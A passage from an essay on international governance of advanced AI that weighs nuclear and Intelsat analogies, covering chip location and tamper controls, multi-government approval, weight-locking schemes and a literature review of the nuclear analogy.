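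Chips have one advantage over uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that makers can design them to report their location and to lock themselves if someone tampers with them. The paper expects such controls to make unauthorised use harder and more expensive as new chips replace old ones, but not to provide perfect security. The rapid growth that makes inventories unreliable would speed up this replacement. If every new chip had the controls from a certain date, and capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the controls would cover about 60 per cent of the world's capacity after one year and 84 per cent after two.

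MacAskill and Hadshar offer an argument for requiring approval from several governments. Suppose that the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into a dictatorship. If four such leaders had to cooperate, the chance that all four would want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. As with two officers in a launch centre, this figure assumes that the leaders go wrong independently. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a war or political movement that pushed all four towards dictatorship, the risk would be at least 5 per cent, about 30 times higher. Members with different politics and different enemies would therefore add more safety than a larger number of similar ones.

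Separating possession from authority also works for AI, at least in outline. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes model locking, in which chips would encrypt a model's weights during training. The laboratory could train and test the model but could not run it elsewhere until an oversight body supplied a key. The laboratory would hold the model as an allied squadron holds a bomb with a coded lock. The scheme would also need limits on training, because a lock on finished weights does not stop someone from creating a dangerous model.

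Interim terms, which let Intelsat's founders postpone the hardest questions, carry over best. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, which suggests that a modest first agreement is worth making. Sastry and colleagues want governments to review rules on computing power at least once a year.

An AGI agreement would need a faster timetable than Intelsat's. Intelsat's members spent 27 months negotiating their permanent terms. At the current rate, the computing capacity that the world adds each quarter would grow eightfold in that time. MacAskill and Hadshar recommend a binding date for renegotiation, because people would design a better system after more thought and with AI's help. Until then, they would fix each country's share of the votes so that no member could gain power by creating more digital citizens.

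Forethought's study acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance in AI were growing, unlike its lead in satellites. The smaller members should therefore care a great deal about what happens if the second round of talks fails.

### Is the nuclear analogy any use?

Hatz's review, the most systematic treatment of the question, covers English-language works that draw explicitly on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. These works fall into four groups: the early years of atomic energy, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

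The critics she cites, including Klyman and Piliero, Sepasspour and Stewart, raise several of the differences already described and add that AI, unlike a bomb, is a general-purpose technology. Other writers point out that governments do not agree about the danger of AI the way many agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

Hatz replies that most authors are not trying to copy nuclear policy. Some borrow its concepts, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals would be deterred from seeking dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Others look for warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers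 were vulnerable. Zaidi and Dafoe are encouraged that influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the bomb between 1944 and 1951.

Hatz is right about how people use the analogy, but her defence sets too low a bar. If learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI counts as a benefit, then any comparison is useful. It is harder to show that we learn more from nuclear history than from aviation, finance or medicine. Her review can't settle that, because she included only works that engaged closely with a nuclear case and drew recommendations from it, which would mostly exclude authors who looked at the history and gave up on it.

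*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats AI as similar to nuclear technology in its consequences but very different in how it spreads, and concludes that traditional treaties may be too slow for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) keeps nuclear arms control as its main reference point for military AI, partly because AI researchers share an intuitive grasp of deterrence. It grants that no analogy is perfect. This familiarity is a good reason to use the analogy when explaining a danger, but it isn't evidence that a policy would work.

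Sastry and colleagues make a stronger case from results. Nobody has carried out an act of nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, even though reactors have produced large amounts of power and North Korea has built a bomb. They think controls on nuclear material probably deserve some of the credit. But this is only one history, and we can't observe what would have happened without the controls.

Hatz found that earlier works on the nuclear analogy mostly focused on the 1940s, when scientists first tried to control the bomb, while recent ones more often study inspections, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control. She suspects AI is developing so quickly that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers finish studying the last one.
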